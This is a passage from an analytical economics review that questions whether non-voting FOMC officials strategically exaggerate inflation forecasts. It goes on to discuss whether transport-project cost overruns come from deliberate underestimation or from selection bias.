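As a group, the officials made inflation forecasts that were too far from the consensus. Nearly two-thirds of their longer-range forecasts missed on the side away from the consensus, compared with the half expected from honest, good forecasting. Growth forecasts show no such pattern. Rülke and Tillmann say the same of unemployment, but the share for one-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts is 0.63, which is as high as some of the inflation figures, and its interval excludes 0.5. That result may be due to chance, but the contrast between inflation and the other variables is less clear than they suggest.

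Officials submitted their forecasts at the same time, although they could revise them after the meeting. An official who wanted to exaggerate relative to the consensus would first have had to guess her colleagues' forecasts, perhaps from the last round or from their speeches. She could also have looked at private forecasts. Rülke and Tillmann repeat the test using the average from a poll of private forecasters that came out a week before the meeting, and S for inflation is between 0.60 and 0.62. So the result doesn't depend on officials knowing each other's numbers.

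### How different are voters and non-voters?

For inflation forecasts, S is 0.64 among non-voters, with an interval well above 0.5, and 0.57 among voters, with an interval that includes 0.5. Rülke and Tillmann conclude that the exaggeration comes from non-voters and that voters' forecasts are unbiased.

That conclusion is too strong for the numbers. An interval from 0.49 to 0.65 does allow for no exaggeration by voters, but it also allows for as much exaggeration as the non-voters show. What we need to know is whether the gap between the groups could be chance. The gap is 0.07. With standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03, the standard error of the gap is

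√(0.05² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.058

if the two samples are independent. The gap is then only about 1.2 standard errors, and a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would turn up more than a fifth of the time if voters and non-voters exaggerated equally. The samples aren't really independent either, since both groups were forecasting the same eight inflation figures.

S also doesn't show whether an official is a hawk or a dove. An S of 0.64 could arise if hawks forecast too much inflation and doves too little, if they did the reverse, which would make no strategic sense, or if each official simply trusted her own analysis too much. Tillmann's study links deviations to preferences, while the S test links them to errors. Rülke and Tillmann reasonably treat the two results as supporting each other, but neither shows on its own that hawks without a vote forecast too much inflation because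 they lack one.

### Who counted as a non-voter

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the sample sizes don't fit the labels. Seven presidents lack a vote each year, so over seven years non-voters can submit at most 49 forecasts at each horizon, but Rülke and Tillmann report between 62 and 80 per horizon when they compare non-voters with the voters' consensus.

Here is roughly how many forecasts each group could have submitted from 1992 to 1998, over all three horizons. The number for governors comes from Banternghansa and McCracken, and the others follow from the voting rotation.

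| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Governors other than the chair | 108 |
| New York president | 21 |
| Other presidents in years with a vote | 84 |
| Other presidents in years without a vote | 147 |

There should be about 213 forecasts from voters and at most 147 from non-voters. Rülke and Tillmann instead report 125 growth forecasts from voters and 236 from non-voters, and 114 inflation forecasts from voters and 214 from non-voters. Many of their "non-voters" must have had a vote when they made their forecasts. Swapped labels wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because voters could not have submitted as many as 236 growth forecasts.

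The most likely explanation is that the "non-voters" are mostly regional presidents and the "voters" are mostly governors. The non-voters even seem to include the New York president, who always votes, because they made 80 forecasts at one horizon and the other eleven presidents could have submitted only 77. But this explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the 125 growth forecasts from voters are more than the governors' 108. The working paper contains no description of how the groups were put together.

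If that explanation is roughly right, the study mainly compares people who work in Washington with people who run regional banks. The difference may still be real, but we can't attribute it to the missing vote. The same doubt applies to some extent to Tillmann's own study, since he worked on both papers and used the same data, although a mistake in one needn't appear in the other.

Even correct labels might not have shown whether S differs with voting status. The natural comparison is between the eleven rotating presidents' forecasts in years with a vote (84 forecasts) and in years without one (147). Even if all the forecasts were independent, the standard error of the difference in S would be about 0.07, so a true difference as large as the one Rülke and Tillmann report would be hard to distinguish from zero.

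### Governors and presidents

Nakazono (2013), in *Strategic behavior of Federal Open Market Committee board members*, explicitly compares governors with non-governors. He tracks how each official's forecast in one round relates to that official's previous forecast and to the previous consensus. The new forecasts depend heavily on both, more than they would if officials made the best use of new information. He finds that governors stay close to the previous consensus, while non-governors move aggressively away from it.

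Suppose the consensus last July was 3%, and news since then points to 3.3%. In Nakazono's account, a governor might forecast 3.1% and a regional president 3.6%. He thinks governors want to give Congress forecasts that fit the policy the committee has chosen, and that regional presidents want to influence the decision.

The comparison with the previous consensus has the advantage that officials could know that number when they wrote their forecasts. But an official who stays close to an old consensus may just be slow to change her mind, not copying anyone. On other evidence, the governors don't look especially conformist. Banternghansa and McCracken measure how many standard deviations each forecast was from the average of the same round. For inflation, the governors' average distance was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the whole committee. The vice chair was closer to the center, at 0.56. If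 Rülke and Tillmann's "voters" are mostly governors, their S of 0.57 doesn't suggest herding either.

Governors and non-governors differ in more than their voting rights. Five of the twelve regional bank presidents vote in any year, so Nakazono's non-governors include many voters. The US president appoints governors, while the directors of a regional bank choose its president. Eichler and Lähner find that governors forecast lower inflation and higher unemployment than regional bank presidents, which fits the governors' reputation as more dovish. Regional bank presidents may want to influence the committee more than governors do, but they would probably forecast differently from governors even if they all had a permanent vote.

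### Comparing presidents with and without a vote

Banternghansa and McCracken's comparison that excludes the governors and the New York Fed president gives little support to the idea that losing a vote makes forecasts more extreme. The rotating presidents' inflation forecasts were on average 0.81 standard deviations from the mean when they had a vote and 0.78 when they didn't. The difference is small, could easily be due to chance, and is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if presidents strategically exaggerated their forecasts when they had no vote.

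The paper also examines each bank separately, which comes fairly close to following the same person in and out of voting, although some banks changed presidents during the period. The table shows the six banks with the most noticeable results, where either voting status seemed to matter or the forecasts were unusually far from the mean.

| Regional bank | Distance from mean inflation forecast, with a vote | Without a vote |
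|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Richmond | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Cleveland | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| Chicago | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Dallas | 1.01 | 0.69 |
| St. Louis | 1.36 | 1.31 |

Forecasts from Minneapolis, Richmond and Cleveland were further from the mean when those banks had no vote, as we would expect if officials were making up for lost influence. Forecasts from Chicago and Dallas were closer to the mean without a vote, though the Dallas difference could easily be due to chance. St. Louis's forecasts were far from the mean with or without a vote. Only four of the eleven rotating banks had forecasts further from the mean without a vote, and several of the others hardly changed. Some of these comparisons rely on as few as six forecasts from voting years, so the result for any single bank is weak evidence.

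Two forecasts can be equally far from the mean even if one is less honest. A president might forecast 3.4% in a voting year because she has good reasons to expect it, and 3.4% in a non-voting year because she wants to frighten her colleagues. A measure of distance treats the two forecasts as the same, although forecasts of the first kind should turn out to be right more often.

Banternghansa and McCracken test this by relating the squared error of each official's inflation forecast to the forecast's distance from the mean. They let the relationship differ for governors, voting presidents and non-voting presidents. For governors and voting presidents, distance from the mean had no clear connection with accuracy. For non-voting presidents, greater distance was associated with larger errors at 10 and 17 months ahead, the horizons that matter most for policy. Banternghansa and McCracken found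 little sign of a similar connection in forecasts of growth or unemployment.

In the 1992–1998 data, presidents without a vote didn't disagree more than voters, but when they disagreed about inflation they were more likely to be badly wrong. This is some of the better evidence for strategic bias in those data. Banternghansa and McCracken suggest that these presidents may have been reporting something like a worst case to influence the voters, but they call this conjecture. Presidents who prepared less carefully in years without a vote could produce the same result. The regressions also use only seven years of data, and the results come from many comparisons between groups, horizons and variables.

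The outliers did little harm to the group's forecast. In nine of twelve comparisons, covering four economic variables at three horizons, the average of the high and low forecasts that the Federal Reserve trimmed was more accurate than the average of those it kept. If one hawk adds 0.3 points and one dove subtracts 0.3, the exaggerations cancel in the average, so a committee with both kinds of official may still produce a fairly accurate consensus. The exaggerations would not fully cancel if most of them came from hawks.

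Tillmann (2011), in *Reputation and Forecast Revisions*, finds a similar pattern in how non-voters revise their forecasts for a given year. If an official raises her forecast from 3% to 3.5%, and forecasts raised like this regularly turn out too high, she is overreacting to news. In data from 1992 to 2000, non-voters overreacted in February when they revised the inflation forecasts they had made the previous July, while voters showed no significant overreaction. By the next July, with the year half over, non-voters were revising their forecasts too little.

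Tillmann attributes this to officials' concern for their reputations rather than an attempt to influence policy. In this explanation, a bold change to a forecast early on, when the outcome is uncertain, makes an official look well informed. Later, she sticks to her number to avoid looking wrong. An official trying to push up interest rates would have no obvious reason to overreact to good news about inflation as well as bad. So the non-voters in this study behaved unusually, but not in the way one would most naturally expect from strategic bias.

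Eichler and Lähner instead use unemployment in each president's own district as a rough measure of the policy she would like, which avoids having to label anyone a hawk or a dove. Earlier research found that officials from districts with low unemployment tended to vote for higher interest rates. The measure also isn't based on the president's own forecasts or votes.

The data cover 440 forecasts from 1992 to 2004. When unemployment rose in a president's district, she tended to forecast lower national inflation and higher national unemployment. The link between district unemployment and inflation forecasts was stronger in years when the president had no vote. For example, a president whose district is doing badly and who wants lower rates might forecast 2.9% inflation when she has a vote and 2.7% when she doesn't, even though her district's troubles are the same in both cases. This is roughly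 what we'd expect if presidents used their forecasts as a substitute for a vote.

Local unemployment could also affect a Reserve Bank president's honest view of the national economy, if she relies on what businesses in her district tell her. But this would be true whether or not she had a vote. It therefore doesn't explain why her forecasts follow local unemployment more closely in years when she can't vote, unless she also relies more on local impressions in those years, for instance because she spends less time on the national data. The same study finds that local conditions also mattered more in the year before a president's reappointment, so influencing interest rates may not be the only reason her forecasts follow her district.

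Researchers disagree about whether losing the vote changes presidents' forecasts. Eichler and Lähner report that a 2015 study by Sheng found no difference between presidents with and without a vote, which contradicts Tillmann's finding. Both findings could be right if the change depends on the policy each president prefers. If hawks without a vote raise their forecasts by 0.1 points and doves without a vote lower theirs by 0.1, the changes could cancel out, leaving the average forecast the same for non-voters as for voters.

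## Other explanations for the Federal Reserve pattern

Tillmann thinks non-voting hawks forecast high inflation because they want to influence policy. He may have cause and effect the wrong way round, since an official who sincerely expects high inflation has a good reason to become a hawk.

### Officials who are hawks because they expect inflation

Suppose an official believes that inflation rises whenever unemployment falls below 5%, while her colleagues think the threshold is 4%. If unemployment is 4.5%, she expects inflation to rise and wants higher interest rates, and her colleagues don't, though all of them are giving honest forecasts.

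Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, found that beliefs like these separated hawks from doves on the committee between 1966 and 1990. They and their research assistants read the transcripts of 268 meetings from those years and recorded which policy each participant wanted and why. All participants had the same forecasts from the Federal Reserve's staff, and those forecasts explain little of the disagreement about rates. The participants' stated reasons explain much more. These reasons reflected different views of the trade-off between inflation and output, meaning how much a rate rise would lower inflation and how much it would reduce production and employment. When Howes and colleagues hold the stated reasons and expectations constant, hawks and doves respond similarly to inflation and output.

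This only partly supports sincere forecasting. An official who thinks a rate rise would cut inflation sharply with few job losses will favor one even if she forecasts the same inflation as everyone else. That belief makes her a hawk without raising her forecast, whereas the belief about unemployment in the example also raises the forecast. The participants also gave their reasons while trying to persuade a committee, and a hawk willing to exaggerate her forecast may also exaggerate her reasons.

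Malmendier, Nagel and Yan avoid that problem because people don't choose when they are born. For each committee member, they calculate the inflation forecast she would make if she learned from the inflation of her own lifetime. These calculated forecasts help predict both how members vote and the inflation forecasts they submit. But an official's memories hardly change from one year to the next, so they can't explain why her forecasts would change when she loses her vote.

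Other lasting differences show up in the forecasts. Eichler and Lähner find that ten years of work in government before joining the committee is associated with an inflation forecast about 0.12 percentage points lower. *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021) extended the set of named forecasts to 2009. In its estimates for 1992 to 2007, the St. Louis and Minneapolis presidents forecast about a quarter of a point more inflation than governors did, after allowing for whether they had a vote. This difference didn't depend on the voting calendar, but we can't tell whether those banks had a different view of the economy or a settled habit of exaggerating.

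Comparing voters with non-voters should filter out lasting differences like these, but it does so poorly if the two groups hold different offices. Suppose a president who wants rates one point higher forecasts 0.3 points more inflation, a governor with the same preference forecasts only 0.1 points more, and voting makes no difference to either. The twelve voters, seven governors and five presidents, would then average about 0.18 points, while the seven non-voters, all presidents, would average 0.3. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that non-voters tilt their forecasts more and might conclude that they were making up for not having a vote.

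Something like this may well have happened in the 1990s data. Schultefrankenfeld looked separately at voting presidents and governors. Presidents who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation, but he found no clear link among governors. These presidents had votes, so the lack of a vote can't explain their high forecasts.

### The interest rate behind the forecast

The pattern is more puzzling because the forecast form tells forecasters to assume the policy they prefer. A hawk who assumes the higher rates she wants should forecast about as much inflation as a dove once policy has had time to work, or less if she is stricter about inflation.

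Hawks in fact forecast more inflation. In forecasts a few months ahead, this is easy to reconcile with the instructions, because interest rate changes take time to affect prices and honest disagreement about the near future would still show. In forecasts a year or more ahead, it suggests that hawks either exaggerate or don't assume their preferred rates.

It isn't clear how firmly officials in the 1990s had been told to base their forecasts on the policy they each thought appropriate. Marquez and Kalfa date the instruction to 2007 and list it as absent from earlier rounds. But Schultefrankenfeld quotes David Romer, who compiled the named forecasts, as writing that members received no specific assumptions about policy and relied on their own judgments of what was appropriate. Romer's account suggests that this was a custom with no formal definition. Nearly all the evidence on non-voters comes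 from before 2007, when an official could reasonably have forecast the inflation she expected under the policy she thought the committee would choose.

This weakens the case for strategic bias among hawks in general, but it doesn't as easily explain why hawks without a vote tilt their forecasts further. One vote out of twelve hardly changes the committee's decisions, so a president should expect roughly the same policy with or without a vote.

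Losing her vote could still change which policy a president has in mind. When she has a vote, she might think of policy as partly her own choice and forecast 2.5% inflation under the rate rise she intends to support. A year later, without a vote, she might forecast 3% under the policy she expects from the others. Her forecast would be higher in the year without a vote, as Tillmann's theory predicts, even though she was honest both times. Nobody has shown that presidents do this, but the named forecasts from the 1990s can't rule it out, because the presidents didn't record which interest rates they assumed.

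Conditioning each forecast on the forecaster's preferred policy can also hide exaggeration. If a hawk expects 2.5% inflation under her preferred policy but reports 3%, her number may match a dove's sincere forecast, and a researcher would see nothing unusual.

### Hawks who were outvoted

Schultefrankenfeld's study gives the most detailed case for a sincere explanation. He used forecasts from 1992 to 2005 by officials who had voted at least once in the preceding half-year. There were 191 forecasts from the February rounds and 139 at each of two horizons from the July rounds. For each official, he calculated the average gap between the interest rate she voted for and the rate the majority set. An official who dissented once in four meetings, for a rate a quarter-point higher, has an average gap of about 0.06 percentage points. When a dissenter didn't say how much higher she wanted the rate,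 he assumed a quarter-point.

He then estimated how this gap relates to the distance between the official's forecast and the most common forecast. The table shows how many percentage points the forecast rises for each extra percentage point the official wanted on the interest rate.

| Quarters ahead | Inflation, all voters | Inflation, presidents | Inflation, governors | Unemployment, all voters |
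|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.30 | 0.36 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.94 | −1.32 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.52 | 0.21 | −0.34 |

The inflation estimates are statistically significant for all voters and for presidents, though some only at the 10% level, but not for governors. Only one unemployment estimate in the table is significant, the one for three quarters ahead. When Schultefrankenfeld measures distance from the mean forecast instead, the five-quarter inflation estimate falls to 0.40 and could easily be due to chance. Dissent also explains only a small part of the differences between forecasts, 4% to 14% for inflation in the version shown here.

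In his explanation, an official arrives at the meeting with a forecast that assumes the interest rate she wants. The majority chooses a lower rate, which she thinks will let the economy overheat, so she raises her inflation forecast and lowers her unemployment forecast. This fits the timing, because officials submit their final forecasts after the vote. The timing also makes strategic bias a little less plausible, since a final forecast can't influence a decision the committee has already made. But it could still influence the next decision, and an official who had exaggerated before the meeting might not want to draw attention to that by correcting her forecast afterwards.

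Schultefrankenfeld assumes that the dissenter's original forecast was close to the majority's and that losing the vote moved it, but nobody can see the forecasts officials held before the vote. If the dissenter expected more inflation from the start, and dissented for that reason, the estimates would look the same.

Honest disagreement about inflation before the vote would also explain the size of the estimates better than the lost vote does. By the estimate for three quarters ahead, an official who dissented at every meeting for an interest rate a quarter-point higher would forecast about 0.34 points more inflation than her colleagues. Few economists would expect a rate a quarter-point lower to raise inflation that much within ten months. She may have wanted a series of rises and voted for only the first, so the true gap in policy could be larger than her dissent shows. But then the effect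 should grow at longer horizons, because policy has more time to work, and the estimate for five quarters ahead is no larger than the estimate for one quarter ahead.

To test for exaggeration, he compared each official's February forecast for the current year with the July update. Among officials who voted with the majority in both rounds or dissented in both, those whose preferred interest rate had risen by one point raised their inflation forecasts by about 0.18 points. In another 25 of the 124 cases, officials had moved between the majority and dissent, and they barely changed their inflation forecasts in response to a higher preferred rate. He concludes that officials who change sides, if anything, moderate their forecasts, perhaps because their votes have already attracted attention.

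That is weak evidence against exaggeration. For an official who votes with the majority, the change in her preferred rate is the change in the actual rate. The actual rate rose by one point between the February and July rounds of 1994 and fell by 1.75 points between the same rounds of 2001, while a dissent typically adds or subtracts a quarter-point. The estimates therefore mostly describe how forecasts moved in years when the committee raised or cut rates. They also measure only the size of revisions, so they would not detect a hawk who had already exaggerated in February and had no need to revise her number in July.

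The officials who changed sides had a vote throughout, so the test has little to do with losing the vote. The February rounds include some presidents who had voted in the autumn and lost their vote in January, but he doesn't examine them separately. His results give a good reason to expect sincere hawks to forecast high inflation, but they hardly concern non-voters, so they don't contradict Tillmann's claim about them.

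### The same presidents in years with and without a vote

Ehrmann and colleagues compared the same presidents when they had a vote and when they didn't, using 160 meetings from 1994 to 2013 and the speeches the presidents gave between meetings. They also checked that unemployment, inflation and bank profits in a president's district didn't predict whether she had a vote.

Ehrmann and colleagues call their two hypotheses loss compensation, in which a president tries harder to persuade when she has no vote, and motivation, in which she tries harder when she has one. In an earlier draft, they trace the first partly to Crawford and Sobel's work on advisers without decision rights, and the second partly to Aghion and Tirole's work on authority.

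Effort at persuasion is hard to observe, so they look at how strongly a president responds to unemployment in her own district. If her district is doing much better or worse than the country, she has more at stake and should speak up more. They measure whether she gives at least one speech on monetary policy between meetings, how long she speaks at the meeting, and how negative her language is. The score for tone is

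100 × (1 − negative words / all words)

A 3,000-word speech with 60 negative words scores 98. The list of negative words is a standard one, adjusted for central bankers, who often say "unemployment" and regard a decline in it as good news.

The table shows how three of the measures respond to district unemployment. The first row uses the size of the gap between district and national unemployment, in either direction. The other two rows use the level of district unemployment, so a negative number means the president's language becomes gloomier as unemployment rises.

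| Behavior | Without a vote | With a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to give a speech | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Tone of speeches | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Tone of first contribution at the meeting | −0.43 | −0.56 |

Presidents respond more strongly on all three measures when they have a vote, which favors motivation as the explanation. The differences are modest in size, and those for speeches are significant at the 5% level, while the one for meeting contributions is significant only at the 10% level. One extra percentage point of unemployment in the district makes a voting president's speeches more negative by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The length of contributions shows no clear pattern. Presidents are about equally likely to give a speech in voting and non-voting years, and they give none in roughly two-thirds of the periods between meetings.

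The difference between voting and nonvoting presidents grows after a meeting with a dissenting vote, when persuasion might tip the next decision. Voting presidents then tie their speeches more closely to conditions in their districts, while nonvoting presidents don't react. If nonvoting presidents were trying to make up for not having a vote, we would expect them to do so especially when the committee is divided.

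Howes and colleagues found that in the meetings of 1966 to 1990, the final decision moved almost one for one with the interest rate the chair wanted. Other participants' preferences had much less effect, and non-voters' had particularly little. These figures don't directly measure persuasion, since a chair may adopt a good argument before stating his own view, but they suggest that non-voters had little influence to gain by working harder. In the model where exaggerating damages an adviser's credibility, an adviser whose report carries very little weight also exaggerates very little.

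Howes and colleagues also find that a member who dissents has less influence at later meetings. A voter who disagrees may therefore avoid dissenting and make her case through a high forecast instead. This gives voters a motive to exaggerate too, which would narrow the difference between their forecasts and those of non-voters.

Some of the evidence on meetings does not favor the motivation explanation. As Ehrmann and colleagues note, a 2005 study by Meade found that non-voting presidents disagreed with chairman Greenspan's interest rate proposals more often than voting presidents did. Meade compared different presidents with each other, so her study is a different test. Presidents may also find it easier to voice disagreement when they don't have to vote.

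Traders react somewhat more to speeches by non-voting presidents than to speeches by voting ones. If they thought that non-voting presidents exaggerated, they should react less. On days with a speech, the yield on three-month government debt moved by 0.023 percentage points on average, and by about 0.006 points less when the speaker had a vote. Ehrmann and colleagues think this is because voting presidents talk more about their own districts, which matter less to national markets. The difference is barely significant, and traders may know less than committee members about who exaggerates.

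This evidence about speeches bears on forecasts only indirectly. Preparing a speech takes time, and a president who can't vote may reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble. Changing an inflation forecast from 3% to 3.3% takes almost no time, so she could put less effort into speeches and still exaggerate her forecasts more. She also risks less embarrassment with a forecast, because the public hears her speeches immediately but can't find out which forecast was hers until ten years later. The measures of tone and frequency also don't show whether what she said was true.

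Still, the results make it more plausible that poor preparation, rather than strategy, explains the larger errors that Banternghansa and McCracken found among non-voting presidents with unusual inflation forecasts.

### District unemployment and the missing vote

Eichler and Lähner's study of regional bias seems to point the other way, because it concerns actual forecasts and finds a stronger bias when presidents have no vote. If unemployment in a president's district rises by one point relative to the national rate, her inflation forecast falls by 0.118 points in a year without a vote and by 0.089 points in a year with one.

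Eichler and Lähner describe the bias as much more pronounced among non-voters, but the difference is 0.029 points, with a standard error of 0.04, so it could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it is small. A president whose district had unemployment two points above the national rate would forecast about 0.06 points less inflation in a year without a vote than in a year with one. Officials' forecasts in the 1990s commonly differed by several times that amount.

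The same study finds no such difference in unemployment forecasts, where the response to district conditions is about 0.03 points whether or not the president has a vote. A president who wanted lower interest rates could support her case with a high unemployment forecast just as well as with a low inflation forecast, so a strategic forecaster should probably bias both. Eichler and Lähner also suggest a non-strategic reason for any difference. The main job of a non-voting president is to bring regional information to the meeting, and she may rely on it more to show that she is doing that job.

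The findings on speeches and forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to. It is reasonably well established that presidents respond more to their districts in speeches when they have a vote. They may respond more in inflation forecasts when they don't have a vote, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

Voting presidents also forecast inflation about 0.035 points higher than non-voting presidents, other things being equal. Eichler and Lähner had predicted the opposite, and they suggest that voters want to show the public how seriously they take inflation. They contrast this result with Tillmann's. Both could be right if exaggeration by hawks and doves cancels out, but Reserve Bank presidents have a reputation as hawks. If most of them are, exaggeration by non-voters should make their average forecast higher than that of voters, not lower.

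Marquez and Kalfa likewise find no difference in the average forecast. In 865 forecasts from 1992 to 2007, having a vote is associated with an inflation forecast 0.018 points higher, with a standard error of 0.021, and they say this doesn't support Tillmann. Their test has the same limitation, since it doesn't separate hawks from doves.

Another of their tests addresses the question more directly. For each bank separately, they relate actual inflation to the bank's forecast and to whether its president had a vote. If a hawkish president adds 0.2 points to her forecast only in years without a vote, actual inflation minus her forecast will be 0.2 points higher in the years when she has a vote. The effect of having a vote should therefore be positive for a hawkish bank and negative for a dovish one.

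Cleveland's president, Jerry Jordan, is someone who might have exaggerated his inflation forecasts to argue for higher rates. He dissented at three meetings in a row in 1998, apparently because he wanted higher rates, and the bank's inflation forecasts in the 1990s were further from the average when it had no vote. A hawk who exaggerated would forecast higher inflation without a vote, but Marquez and Kalfa estimate that Cleveland's forecasts were 0.07 points lower without one, with a standard error of about 0.15. That estimate is so imprecise that Jordan could have added 0.2 points when he had no vote and the test might have missed it. The estimates for Atlanta, Boston, Chicago and Dallas are also too imprecise to show an effect of voting on inflation forecasts.

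### What remains of the strategic explanation

Tillmann's description of hawks and doves without a vote may well be accurate, but strategy isn't needed to explain most of the pattern. Voting presidents who want higher rates also forecast more inflation, and people often want higher rates because they expect more inflation.

His claim that the missing vote causes extra exaggeration has much weaker support. Part of the difference between voters and non-voters may be a difference between governors and presidents, and the studies that compare the most similar groups find differences that are small, imprecise or in the opposite direction from the one he claims. Strategic bias remains possible, since none of these studies is precise enough to rule out an exaggeration of 0.1 points, but the FOMC is not a proven case of advisers distorting their forecasts because they lack a vote.

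A better test would follow each president's forecast for the same year across the January change in voting rights. For example, a president without a vote forecast 1996 inflation in July 1995, then forecast it again in February 1996, when she had a vote. If she had been exaggerating to make up for the missing vote, her second forecast should move back towards the consensus. The forecast of a president who lost her vote that January should move further from the consensus, in the direction that supports the policy she prefers.

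Every January, four of the eleven rotating banks gain a vote, four lose one, and three remain without. The last group shows how much forecasts normally move between the two rounds. The researcher would count each movement as positive if it supports the bank president's preferred policy, so that exaggeration by hawks and doves doesn't cancel out. She would have to classify the presidents as hawks or doves from their votes in other years or from newspaper coverage, not from the forecasts themselves.

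The data should be sufficient. Because the Federal Reserve releases names after ten years, named forecasts from 1992 to 2015 should now be available, and they include 23 January changes. That gives up to 92 cases of a bank gaining a vote and 92 of a bank losing one. Suppose half of these presidents have a clear policy preference, and that a president's distance from the consensus typically changes by 0.2 points between rounds for ordinary reasons. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would then be

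0.2 × √(1/46 + 1/46) ≈ 0.04

If presidents exaggerate by 0.1 points when they have no vote, their forecasts should become 0.1 points more extreme when they lose a vote and 0.1 points less extreme when they gain one. The changes in the two groups would then differ by 0.2 points, about five times the standard error. Changes of president would reduce the sample and shared surprises would make the estimate less precise, but an effect of that size should still be easy to detect.

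The later forecasts would also help test whether the pattern reflects differences in the policy each participant assumes. Since 2012, participants have written down the interest rates they consider appropriate, so a researcher can check whether a president's assumed policy changes when she gains or loses a vote. Poor preparation is harder to rule out. A president who pays less attention should respond more slowly to news about both growth and inflation, while one who wants to influence the interest rate has more reason to shade only some of her forecasts.

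## Forecasts by planners, government agencies and company staff

Outside the Federal Reserve, the right to decide rarely rotates on a schedule. A planner who estimates the cost of a railway never gains the power to approve it, so researchers can't compare her estimates with and without that power. They can instead study forecasts by people who clearly want a project, budget or product to go ahead. Some of these forecasts miss by far more than the few tenths of a point at issue in the FOMC data, but the motive is harder to isolate.

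### Transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries, completed between 1927 and 1998 and worth about $90 billion in total. It compares each project's final construction cost with the estimate available when the authorities decided to build, after adjusting for inflation.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation, in points |
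|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

The final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects. Overruns may be worse than this sample suggests, since managers of projects with embarrassing overruns have a reason to keep their accounts private. Rail planners also overestimated demand, and actual passenger traffic averaged about half of their forecasts.

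Project promoters object that early estimates are bound to be rough, and that projects change. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, cost more partly because its builders added safer crossings, fences and better sidewalks. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the early estimate is the one decision makers had when they decided. They also suspect that promoters leave out items like these on purpose and add them later, one at a time.

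Nearly all these estimates missed in the same direction, whereas rough estimates should miss in both. Among the 111 projects with a known decision date, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no sign that overruns had shrunk over 70 years. They argue that honest forecasters, even naturally optimistic ones, would have noticed and corrected their mistakes by then. They conclude that lying is the best explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it.

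The argument from learning isn't very strong. Overruns vary so much from project to project that a slow improvement could easily go undetected in 111 cases. Planners also need feedback to learn, and an engineer may estimate her second railway before she finds out what the first one cost. Wishful belief therefore remains possible, especially if each generation of planners thinks its own project is unusually well run.

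Interviews provide better evidence of intent. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues recount, the planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. Many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts because a local elected official wanted it to go ahead. Some forecasters defended low estimates as a way to save public money, arguing that contractors spend whatever the budget allows. Wachs covered only a few projects, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

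These accounts involve more than one motive. US cities compete for federal transit grants, and a mayor who wants a rail line does not decide whether his city gets one of these grants. If he sends the federal government a cost estimate that he knows is too low, that is strategic bias. The planner who produced the estimate may not care whether the line is built and may simply be doing what her boss wants.

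A forecaster can also mislead people without inventing a number, by presenting a best case as a reasonable estimate. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors in the prospectus that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the original forecast as a best case that assumed no delays, design changes or trouble with the geology. An investor who took it for an average was badly misinformed, even if every engineer involved thought it was possible.

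### Overruns without any bias

Costs can exceed estimates most of the time even when every estimate is honest. Suppose a ministry is considering five railway lines that would each cost $100 million. Its engineers estimate $70 million, $85 million, $100 million, $115 million and $130 million, so their errors average zero. The ministry then builds the lines that look cheapest, which are the ones its engineers underestimated.

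| Lines the ministry builds | Average estimate | Average actual cost | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest one | $70 million | $100 million | 43% |
| The cheapest two | $77.5 million | $100 million | 30% |
| The cheapest three | $85 million | $100 million | 20% |
| All five | $100 million | $100 million | 5% |

If the ministry builds two lines, both run over budget, by an average of 30%. This happens without anyone lying, because the ministry picks the lines whose costs the engineers underestimated. The lines with overestimated costs are never built, so nobody finds out that they would have come in under budget. The fewer lines the ministry approves, the worse its record looks. The 5% in the last row arises instead because a $30 million error is a larger percentage of $70 million than of $130 million.

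Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that selected projects will exceed their estimated costs on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, whenever uncertain estimates have some influence on which projects go ahead. To see how large the effect might be, they simulated choosing from 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's investment plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to both, and picked the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefits relative to cost. The chosen projects overran by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when the standard deviation was 50%.

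So selection alone could produce the 28% overrun that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, but in this simulation the estimates would have to be very inaccurate. With tougher competition, smaller errors would be enough. When the simulated planners chose only a tenth of the projects, errors of 40% produced overruns of nearly 40%. The effect is weaker when some projects are much better than others, because the best ones are then chosen despite the errors.

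For selection to cause overruns, officials must also pay attention to the estimates. If they choose a railway for political reasons and look up the cost afterwards, they aren't favoring underestimated projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that some studies have found that the ratio of benefits to costs has little or no effect on which projects governments choose. Eliasson and Fosgerau answer that money is scarce, so the cost almost always matters, and that officials discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. This early screening causes overruns only if errors in the rough early figures carry over into the published ones, which seems likely but isn't certain.

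If selection explains the overruns, the lack of improvement over 70 years is less suspicious, because engineers whose estimates are right on average across all proposals have no bias to correct. But better methods should reduce overruns, because with smaller errors the chosen projects' costs would be underestimated by less. So if forecasting methods did improve over those decades, selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

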